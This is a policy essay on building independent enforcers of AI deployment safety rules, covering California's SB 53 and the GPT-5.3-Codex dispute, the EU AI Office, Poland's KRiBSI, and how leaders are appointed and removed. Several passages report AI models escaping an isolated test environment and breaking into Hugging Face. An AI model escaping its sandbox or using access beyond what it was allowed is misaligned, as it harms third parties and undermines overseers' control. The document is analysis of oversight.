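# How to Build and Check an Independent Enforcer of AI Deployment Safety Rules

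## What enforcement bodies do, and what independence means

Deployment safety rules are the conditions that an AI model or system must meet before release and while it is available. Legislatures write some of them, and AI companies write others for themselves. An enforcement body is one that can demand information under such rules, test a model, order changes, block a release or punish a breach, or one whose findings decide whether someone else takes any of these steps. Aviation, banking and medicine have had such bodies for decades. Most of the specialised ones in AI are at most a few years old, and many have no power to order anything.

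Enforcement bodies need independence because developers and governments can both have reasons to pressure them. A developer can lose a great deal of money when a release is delayed, and a government may want the investment, the tax revenue or the model itself. How much this pressure achieves depends on where in the enforcement process they can apply it, so it helps to follow the process from start to finish.

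### One release through the chain

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides. Enforcement involves a rule, information about the model, a test, a decision, a sanction and an appeal, and the dispute includes most of these steps.

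SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own framework for preventing catastrophic risk and then follow it, so OpenAI wrote the most important part of the rule it has to follow. The statute's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators softened the bill before it passed to overcome industry pushback, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that they limited some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm, excused misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

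OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behaviour once a model reaches "high" cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level, and the Midas Project saw no sign of the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but that the safety report published with the model made clear that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over extended periods. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The regulated company had written the rule and also interpreted it when releasing the model.

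The next link is information, over which the developer has a lot of discretion. SB 53 requires a developer to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and to file confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The bill exempts both from the state's public records law, according to the digest on CalMatters. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). From January 2027, the public will get an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, according to another law firm, ZwillGen.

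Some serious events are never reported through this channel. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the reporting duty excludes the kind of safety evaluation the company was running and covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI told the public anyway, but another company could have kept quiet.

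OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex for long-range autonomy itself. It has no definitive measure of that capability, so it ran proxy evaluations, and internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, concluded that the model lacked it. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither side could cite a test by someone with no stake in the release, and anyone who could have influenced OpenAI's choice of proxies could have influenced the result.

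SB 53 requires no permit for a release, so that decision was OpenAI's. California's attorney general then had to decide whether to investigate, and the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation and that only the attorney general can recover it, through a civil action. Whether a company is penalized for a breach therefore depends on one elected official's priorities. The Midas Project can complain, publish and lobby, but it cannot sue for the penalty.

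A developer that loses such a case can appeal, and it can also challenge a law in court before anyone enforces it. In December 2025 the AI company xAI asked a federal court to block a different California statute, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Although a company can appeal a penalty, SB 53 gives a watchdog no equivalent way to challenge the absence of one.

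### The main kinds of body

Three bodies handled parts of that chain, but none handled all of it. They are also of different types. A company's own committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews releases from inside the firm. A unit inside an executive is part of the government of the day or, for the EU AI Office, the European Commission. A separate agency has its own leadership and is outside the ministries, as Britain's Financial Services Authority was when it supervised banks. Licensed private verifiers are government-approved companies that check other companies. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, for instance, a data protection commissioner accredits the certifiers. The usual term for such a firm in American proposals is independent verification organization, or IVO.

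A public prosecutor differs from the other enforcement bodies because AI is a small part of the job and the powers are general. That can be an advantage. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53's reporting duty had missed, and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the office sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

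The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is right, the legal power to demand documents produced very little before California sued.

### Independent from whom, and over what

A body is independent of a particular party for a particular class of decisions, so calling it independent is incomplete without naming both. OpenAI's committee presumably takes no orders from any minister, but it sits wholly inside the firm whose releases it judges. California's attorney general can choose whom to sue without asking the legislature, but the legislature set the penalty. Economists who study central banks similarly distinguish between a bank that is free to choose its goals and one that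 is free only to choose the instruments for reaching goals that politicians set.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, divide independence into two parts. The body must form its own view of what to do, and it must be able to act on that view without outside restriction. They apply both parts to the body's relations with elected politicians and with the regulated industry.

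They also distinguish formal from actual independence. Formal independence is the protection from outside direction that a body's law, charter or contract provides. Their measure of it covers how long the leaders serve, who appoints and can dismiss them, whether politicians can overturn the body's decisions, where its budget comes from, who controls its staffing, and what powers it has. Actual independence is how far a body decides its cases without outside direction, threats or rewards. To assess it, they look at how often people move between the body and politics or industry, how often the two sides meet, and how much outsiders influence the body's budget, its internal organisation and the regulation itself.

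Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal independence from politicians with independence in practice at sixteen European regulators of finance, telecoms and competition, and found only a weak relationship. A fitted line has a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounts for about 5% of the variation in practical independence. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less so. Someone who read only the statutes would therefore have misjudged several of these regulators. This doesn't show that legal protections are useless, because with sixteen cases and such a wide standard error, the data are consistent with a strong link or with none.

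Gilardi and Maggetti also argue that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal from industry. That conclusion seems hasty for AI. A minister who wants to attract a developer's next data centre can pass the developer's wishes on to the regulator, even if the developer never contacts the regulator itself. A test for industry influence that counts only direct contacts would miss this.

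Independence also does not guarantee good work. The Financial Services Authority was independent formally and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff, but critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis. The government then planned to break it up.

### What counts as capture

Capture happens when a body's decisions steadily shift away from its mandate and towards the interests of those it regulates, or of another narrow group. The idea comes mostly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation is in general "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). On Stigler's account, the industry wanted the regulation in the first place, so it has no need to corrupt a good regulator.

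Later writers narrowed the claim. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the economic literature distinguishes a broad sense of capture, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated firms manipulate the agency meant to control them. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), count regulation as captured only if it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's because of the industry's own intent and action. Their definition is the most useful for judging a real body because it specifies the evidence to look for: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift away from that interest, and something the industry did to cause the shift.

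A single decision that pleases industry provides none of these. Suppose California never brings a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general may have yielded to pressure. But the office may also have concluded that the framework really was ambiguous, lacked staff who could assess a proxy test of autonomy, or correctly applied a statute that legislators had already weakened. In that last case, industry would have influenced the rule itself, and replacing the enforcer would not solve the problem.

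Strict rules do not disprove capture either. Dickinson argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because the benefits of a bad rule go to a few well-organised firms while its costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Dickinson adds that burdensome rules can shut out smaller competitors, and would therefore leave most of the work to general law and the courts. But a damages suit usually comes after harm has occurred, whereas a deployment rule is meant to prevent it. Gilardi and Maggetti also found regulators neither under systematic political control nor systematically captured, which is evidence against the strong form of Dickinson's argument. However, none of their evidence comes from a field in which the regulated firms run most of the tests.

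### What governments have built so far

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest count of AI enforcement bodies outside the United States and China. It defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but have influence as markets or rule-makers. The sample ranges from Kenya and Peru to Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

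Five researchers worked from 8 June to 30 July 2026. They started with the OECD and UNESCO inventories, then searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministries' guidance. They used an eight-step test to decide whether each document governs general-purpose AI, and kept 101 documents. A language model helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked every one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

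The documents name 144 bodies with some role in governing AI. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those nine are institutes without enforcement powers: the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian ones. None of the other safety or evaluation institutes named in the sample has enforcement powers either. Roughly half of the 144 bodies have them, but these are mostly ministries and older regulators with other duties. Of the 31 bodies that governments created or proposed specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

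These governments have set up testing but have not connected it to the decision. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 90 provide for self-assessment by the organization being tested, and 30 allow for an independent third party. Six of the 136 are in binding law.

The count records the powers a body has on paper, not its staff, its budget or how it uses those powers, and it misses any body that the documents do not name. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions cannot be generalised to the rest of the world. A body can also have more influence than its legal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the Emirates that ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance risks losing its licence. An institute with no legal powers might have similar influence if developers feared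 its findings, but a count of mandates cannot measure that.

### Three questions for any decision

It is therefore more useful to ask who could change each decision than to study an organisation chart, which shows little about independence. The answer should include people the statute never mentions, such as whoever drafts the company's framework, picks the proxy test or decides what to hand over under a subpoena.

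Another question is whether outsiders can tell what an enforcer is doing. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody outside the attorney general's office could tell whether an investigation was under way or had been dropped. There can be good reasons for that silence, such as protecting a case, but it hides improper pressure just as well.

Correction means any lawful way to reverse an enforcement body's wrong decision, make the body act, or replace the people who run it. A court can cancel a wrongful fine years later, but a wrongly allowed release is harder to undo because people may have been using the model for months before anyone establishes the error.

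## Choosing where the body sits in government

An enforcement body's place in government determines who can give its staff orders, who controls its budget, and which other goals compete with its work. Governments have mostly considered four options for an AI body: a unit inside a ministry, a separate agency, an existing regulator that takes on AI as an extra duty, and, where countries share a market, an agency above the national level.

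A ministry unit is cheap and quick to set up, and its inspectors work beside the officials who draft the next version of the rules, but they answer to the minister. A separate agency removes its inspectors from the minister's command but takes longer to build. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Bruegel, reports that the EU founded its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in June 2024 and expects to need about four years to make it fully operational. An existing regulator already has inspectors, procedures and knowledge of its industry, though AI has to compete with its older duties. A supranational agency is harder for any single government to pressure, but it can have only the powers the treaties allow.

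Most EU countries have chosen existing regulators. By early 2026, 19 of the 27 had named or proposed authorities to enforce the EU's AI Act, and 17 of those divided the work among several bodies, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority*. France plans to use 14, while Germany and Hungary have two each. Lithuania gave the whole job to its communications regulator. Only Poland created a new institution to do all of it, arguing that it has too few AI specialists for its regulators to compete over them. But when Norway pooled its financial examiners, assigning the same ones to banks and insurers, it lost more in specialist knowledge than it gained in consistency.

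Some evidence suggests that separation from politicians improves decisions. Bruegel cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries that found the formally independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Two other studies of competition enforcement found that the benefit disappears when a government keeps control in practice. Bruegel also cites a finding that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. But several of those regulators were already separate agencies, so the finding is better evidence that lobbying works than that moving a regulator out of a ministry protects it from lobbying.

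### The AI Office inside the Commission

The EU put its most powerful AI enforcer inside its executive, the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on, and it does so through the AI Office. The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It is not a separate legal entity, and the Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Its staff therefore answer, through the department's director-general, to the commissioners, who are politicians.

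The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence that escalates:

- **Information (Article 91).** The Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If that information is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists formally warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code.
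- **Measures (Article 93).** The Office can require a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can make the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
- **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

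The Office can obtain evidence that a developer wants to withhold, and it can take a model off the market without waiting for a prosecutor to win a case. It does not license releases. California's SB 53 provides for no comparable office.

Most of these steps are optional, however. Before it requests access or orders a measure, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle without a formal finding that they broke the rules. Settling can be much faster than litigation, but because nobody has to establish what the developer did wrong, it is hard to tell a good bargain from a politically convenient one.

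The Office's staff of more than 125 also covers policy, research and international relations, and its parent department, DG CONNECT, funds and promotes European AI. A decision to restrict a European developer's model would therefore come from a department that is also responsible for promoting European developers.

### Who has to be independent

The AI Act requires each national authority to exercise its powers "independently, impartially and without bias", according to *Article 70* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Governments must give these authorities adequate money, equipment and expert staff, review their needs every year and report to the Commission every two years. Article 70 does not require an authority to sit outside a ministry or expressly forbid ministers from giving it instructions. EU law sets a stronger standard for data protection authorities, "complete independence",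 which the EU's Court of Justice has read as ruling out even indirect outside influence.

Article 70 does not apply to the Commission, but Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be completely independent and forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government or other body. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) therefore overstates the gap when it argues that no requirement equivalent to Article 70's exists at EU level.

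But that duty protects the Commission only from outsiders, so it does not shield the AI Office's staff from the commissioners. It also guards against instructions better than against incentives. Commissioners who delay a fine because they fear a tariff are arguably using their own judgment about Europe's interests, as the treaties require. The officials who prepared the fine would have no legal ground to object.

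### Trade pressure on enforcement

Critics of the Commission mostly point to two delays. In 2025, after American tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. In early 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly ordered the delay of a fine that the competition department had already prepared over Google's search engine. More than thirty civil society organisations called this a capitulation to American pressure, according to Zenner and Koomen, who do not give the Commission's side of either episode.

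In the Apple and Meta cases, the Commission's public position was that its digital rules do not target American companies and are not up for negotiation in trade talks. Under the DMA, the Commission should aim to decide within twelve months of opening a case. It opened these two in late March 2024 and fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025, about four weeks late. The delay could reflect the trade calendar, or lawyers checking decisions they expected to defend in court. The Google episode would be much stronger evidence of political interference if, as reported, the officials on the case had finished their work and a politician held it back.

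Bruegel adds two older examples. The Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 after American pressure, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts. These examples have limited relevance here because the Commission was deciding which rules to propose, and an independent enforcer would have had no say in that.

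Bruegel also concedes that there is no evidence yet that the Commission has wrongly enforced the DMA, the AI Act or the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers harmful content on online platforms. This is partly because a case that nobody opens leaves little evidence. A Commission that wants to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology might instead punish American firms too eagerly. All of these episodes happened before the AI Office had the power to compel anyone, so they are evidence about the Commission as a whole and not about the Office's own conduct.

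### Italy and Poland

Italy gave the main enforcement roles to two existing government agencies. Its AI law of September 2025 makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems and penalises breaches. The Agency for Digital Italy oversees the organisations that certify AI systems. Both agencies are close to the government, and the prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of the cybersecurity agency.

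In its November 2024 opinion on the Italian bill, the Commission reminded Italy that authorities supervising AI in policing, migration, the courts and democratic processes need the same independence as data protection authorities. That standard comes from Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which is stricter than Article 70 and covers only these sensitive uses. The Commission was therefore not ruling that government agencies are generally unfit to enforce the Act. Italy's parliament kept both agencies in the final law.

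According to interface, Poland's digital ministry wanted a more independent body. In September 2025 it proposed a new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI) with its own bureau. The plan called for 100 bureau staff by 2027 and a budget of 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act does not require a new budget unit. It suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, and later a place within the telecoms regulator.

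The digital ministry then drafted two versions of the bill, one with the bureau and one without, and the government chose the one without. KRiBSI would still make the decisions, but its staff would work in the digital ministry. The ten-year budget fell by about 38%, to 278 million złoty, and the planned staff fell to 70. Another redraft in February 2026 took exclusive authority over these employees away from KRiBSI's chair and left it with the ministry's director general.

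The final law, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), was published in Dziennik Ustaw in July 2026 and keeps this arrangement. KRiBSI has a chair, two deputies, and four members named by the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. The law declares them all independent in their functions, and only KRiBSI can rule that someone broke the rules. But ministry employees carry out its inspections. They are independent by law while they act for KRiBSI, but their careers depend on the ministry, and the director general only has to "cooperate" with the chair on personnel matters. The chair's salary also comes from the minister's part of the state budget.

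Another provision makes this dependence more serious. For 150 złoty, a company can ask KRiBSI for a binding opinion on how the law applies to its AI system. If KRiBSI does not answer within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, the company's own legal interpretation becomes the opinion. KRiBSI can correct a mistaken opinion later, unless the opinion has had or could have irreversible effects, and the company cannot suffer for having relied on it. A ministry could therefore weaken enforcement by leaving posts unfilled, without interfering in individual cases.

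The first chair comes from the same ministry. *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (Łozińska, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of one of the ministry's departments. The lower house elected Krzypkowska a week later by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. *Sejm* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reports that Krzypkowska had previously run the ministry's research department and been responsible for Poland's national language model and two AI computing centres. Someone who built the government's AI programme therefore now leads the supervision of AI, with inspectors whom the ministry employs. In a country short of AI specialists, there may be few other ways to gain that experience.

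KRiBSI has only been able to carry out inspections and impose fines since 28 October, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026), so it is too early to judge how independent it is in practice. On paper, the two countries' arrangements have different weaknesses. An Italian prime minister can replace the head of the main authority. In Poland, a minister cannot dismiss KRiBSI's chair, but the minister's department controls most of what the chair needs to do the job.

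### Separating promotion from safety

Polish law also requires KRiBSI to support innovation and economic competitiveness. Japan once similarly combined promotion and safety in nuclear power, as the United States did in offshore drilling, and both countries separated the two roles after a disaster.

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, a commission appointed by parliament concluded that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's power, but the regulators had not made TEPCO deal with the risk.

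In September 2012 Japan handed nuclear safety to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, its first such refusal under the standards adopted after the Fukushima accident. The old agency probably would not have made the same decision.

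Most of the authority's first employees came from the agency it replaced, because separation did not give Japan new experts. The government could also still change the authority's remit, and in 2023 it moved the limit on how long reactors may operate into a law that the economy ministry administers. The authority's commissioners approved the related changes to its own rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific or technical finding justified them.

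The American reform went less far. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and enforced drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A presidential commission found that the agency had long put revenue ahead of safety, and that its staff lacked the training and resources to keep up with deepwater drilling. By October 2011 the department had split the agency's work among three of its own offices, one each for leasing, revenue and safety.

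The presidential commission had wanted a safety agency with more protection from politics, under a director with a fixed term. Instead, the interior secretary could dismiss the new safety bureau's director at any time, and the leasing and safety bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, who still had to weigh revenue against safety. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the restructuring had not addressed long-standing weaknesses in investigations and enforcement. Three years later the department loosened parts of a well-control rule that it had adopted in response to the disaster.

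These cases cannot establish whether separation prevented accidents, because major accidents are rare and both countries changed their technical rules at the same time. They are better evidence about who made the decisions. Japan's economy ministry lost the power to decide whether a reactor was safe, while the American interior secretary kept authority over both drilling safety and leasing. A new agency that stays under the old minister, as the American bureau did, leaves much of the problem unsolved.

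### What EU law allows an agency to do

The EU cannot simply copy Japan, because its treaties limit the powers that a new agency can have. The limit goes back to the Court of Justice's *Meroni* judgment of 1958, which allowed EU institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can review, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

The Court relaxed this in 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when markets were under threat. The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions for its use and courts could review the result. An agency can therefore have some discretion within fixed limits. Lawmakers relied on this when they created AMLA, which can supervise financial companies directly and fine them.

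For AI, it is hard to tell which decisions are technical. Demanding documents, testing a model, checking whether a developer did what it promised and setting a fine under a clear formula would probably qualify. Deciding whether a developer has reduced a systemic risk *enough* is harder to call technical. Bruegel considers the legal risk low because the AI Act is mainly a product safety law whose enforcer has little discretion. But it acknowledges in the same brief that judging measures against systemic risk is complex and may be subjective. For the most capable models, this judgment may be the most important one an enforcer makes.

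### The case for and against an EU agency

Bruegel agrees with Zenner and Koomen that the Commission is too exposed to politics to enforce digital law well, but they disagree about whether AI should move to an agency now. Bruegel recommends starting with an agency for the DSA. Zenner and Koomen want a single Digital Enforcement Agency for AI, platforms and data. The EU would create it during the 2028–2034 budget period by converting an existing agency for health and digital funding. It would have 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission's own enforcement teams. Zenner works for a member of the European Parliament, though the paper presents its views as personal.

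Bruegel uses a simple game to explain how an independent agency would resist trade threats. The EU gains something by enforcing its rules against an American company, but loses more if the United States retaliates. When retaliation is certain, enforcement leaves the EU with a net loss, while giving way leaves it with zero, so the Commission gives way. If an independent agency makes the decision, the Commission cannot give way. According to Bruegel, the United States would eventually stop retaliating, because retaliation hurts it too and would no longer achieve anything. Bruegel compares this to Britain, where the government cannot stop its communications regulator, Ofcom, from investigating the social network X, despite American threats.

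The argument assumes that the United States will retaliate against the Commission even at a cost to itself, which is why the Commission gives way, but that it won't do the same against an agency. If it would, the EU ends up with *B − D* again and can no longer avoid retaliation by backing down. The United States could also threaten to retaliate over the rules themselves, which the Commission would still draft. Bruegel's own example of the cloud certification scheme suggests that this can work. An agency would still make it harder to trade away an individual case, but its effect on tariffs is uncertain.

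Bruegel's main objection to moving AI enforcement from the Commission to an agency is that the rules are still changing. Legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Commission proposed amending the Act three years later, before all of it applied. Officials who handle cases know where a rule fails, and within the Commission they can tell the colleagues who draft the next one. If they moved to an agency, the Commission might stop listening to them.

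Zenner and Koomen reply that the timing will look different by 2028, when the relevant parts of the Act will have applied for about two years. They also doubt that being in the same institution helps much, since the AI Office and the Commission's platform teams have struggled to coordinate even on deepfakes. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because two years of enforcement may not settle the rules for a technology that changes this quickly, and poor coordination within one institution today does not show that two institutions would coordinate better.

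The objection is about where the experts work, but political pressure acts on whoever makes the final decision. The AI Office's staff could therefore stay in the Commission while a board that no commissioner can instruct decides on breaches and fines. KRiBSI works roughly like this, and the arrangement would have the same weakness in Brussels. The board could decide only the cases that the staff bring to it, and the staff's superiors could slow those cases down.

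Even an agency that took the staff too would not be fully independent of the Commission. Zenner and Koomen would let the Commission keep deciding which models pose systemic risk, partly to satisfy *Meroni*. That label triggers the strictest duties, so the Commission could still spare a developer those duties by withholding it. If the EU chooses this design, it would help to base the label on published technical criteria that leave little discretion, and to let the agency request a decision when a model appears to meet them.

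Article 112 of the AI Act requires an evaluation of the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and, by August 2029, an assessment of whether the EU needs a separate agency. The Commission will carry out both reviews, even though it would lose powers to a separate agency.

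## Appointing and removing the people in charge

A government can appoint an enforcement body's leaders only when a seat falls vacant, but the threat of dismissal can affect every decision they make in between. Removal protection takes away most of that threat by allowing dismissal only for stated causes, such as neglect or misconduct. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled out this protection for most federal regulators, so American designers now have to rely more on their other design choices.

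### Choosing the leaders

A politician who nominates every member can fill a body with allies. For the five-member board of California's privacy agency, the governor picks two members, and the attorney general, a Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly pick one each. This stops the governor from controlling the board alone, but whoever appointed a member can still dismiss them. Poland's KRiBSI takes four of its seven members from other regulators, so its independence depends partly on who appoints the people running those regulators.

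A nominator can also weaken enforcement by leaving seats empty, which avoids a public fight over a candidate. A deadline helps, provided that the choice passes to someone else if the nominator misses it.

Confirmation by a legislature exposes weak nominees to questioning and gives opponents a chance to block them. It is a weaker check when there is only one candidate, as there was for KRiBSI's first chair. A legislature that dislikes the rules can also refuse to confirm anyone. Governments get around confirmation by naming acting heads, who have the powers of the office but can lose them at any time. Limiting how long acting heads can serve reduces this problem. So does having a board, because the main US law on filling vacancies does not let the president name acting members of most independent commissions.

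Qualification rules keep out people whose only merit is loyalty, but vague rules are easy to satisfy. For example, a company's lobbyist and an academic critic would both meet a requirement for "experience in technology policy."

### The Irish appointment

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU privacy regulator for Meta and several other technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney one of the commission's three commissioners. She had been a lobbyist for Meta, first at Facebook in Ireland and then at WhatsApp.

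EU law requires commissioners to be appointed through a transparent procedure and to have the qualifications, experience and skills for the job. It also bars them from incompatible work while in office, but it sets no minimum gap between working for a company and regulating it. The privacy group noyb said that Meta was now in effect regulating itself. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the selection process lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest.

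The government defended the appointment by saying that the Public Appointments Service, an independent state body, had run an open competition and recommended Sweeney. The European Commission said that appointments are a matter for national governments. A practical argument for hiring from industry is that people who have worked inside a platform know how it makes decisions and which documents to ask for.

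The critics complained mainly about ties to industry, and an open competition is a better answer to the charge that a minister rewarded a friend. Politico reported that the selection panel included a lawyer who had advised technology companies. If so, a panel can be independent of ministers without being independent of the industry. None of this shows that Sweeney has favoured Meta, and an appointment alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

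A better rule would require a minimum gap between working for a supervised company and being appointed, and would make the selection panel disclose its own conflicts. Having commissioners stand aside from cases about their former employers instead works poorly when one company accounts for much of the caseload. An AI regulator supervising only a few large developers would have the same problem, so it should deal with conflicts before the appointment.

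### One head or several, and for how long

A single head can act quickly and is easy to hold responsible, but anyone who wants to influence the body has only one person to persuade or replace. A board is harder to influence, and a member who loses a vote can publish a dissent. According to the Cato Institute (2026), early supporters of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau chose a single director partly because commissions compromise and usually include members who are sceptical of regulation. After critics accused the bureau of overreach, a bill in Congress proposed a bipartisan commission instead.

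Who picks a board's chair also matters, because the chair usually controls the agenda and much of the staff. If a new government can name a chair from the sitting members, it gains influence before any seat falls vacant. Letting the members elect their own chair prevents this.

If terms are longer than the electoral cycle, members do not all owe their jobs to the current government. Staggering the terms so that they end in different years stops one government from replacing everyone at once. Members can undermine this by resigning early to let a friendly government choose their successors. A rule that successors serve only the rest of the term limits the benefit of resigning early. A legislature can also undermine staggered terms by adding seats to the board and letting the government fill them.

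Members who can be reappointed have a reason to please whoever makes that decision, especially near the end of a term. Limiting members to one term removes this incentive, but the hope of a good job afterwards can still influence them, and the body has to give up experienced people.

### Grounds for removal

Removal protection is meant to stop a government from dismissing officials over decisions it dislikes. Governments usually get around it by finding a pretext, since most people have made some mistake that an opponent could present as misconduct. The removal procedure therefore matters as much as the list of permitted grounds. Officials need to see the evidence and have time to answer it, and a court needs the power to keep them in office while it decides the case.

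A government can also remove a regulator by abolishing the job. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority in 2012, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this breached the regulator's independence. A statute can guard against this by transferring sitting members to any successor body, although a later legislature may be able to repeal that provision.

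### How quickly a new government can take over a board

Take a board of five people with five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A new government takes office, none of the sitting members supports it, and nobody resigns. It can fill this many seats:

| | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection, all seats occupied | 1 | 3 |
| Removal protection, one seat already vacant | up to 2 | up to 4 |
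| No removal protection | 5 | 5 |

If board members are protected from removal, the government gets a majority on the board when the third term ends, during its third year in office. A vacancy it inherits can bring that forward by a year. Without that protection, the government can replace the whole board as fast as the legislature confirms its nominees.

The government may not need to appoint anyone to gain control of the enforcer. If two of the five members had supported the government, it could dismiss the other three and leave its allies in charge. A quorum rule requiring at least three members to take part in any decision would force the government to fill at least one seat before those allies could decide anything.

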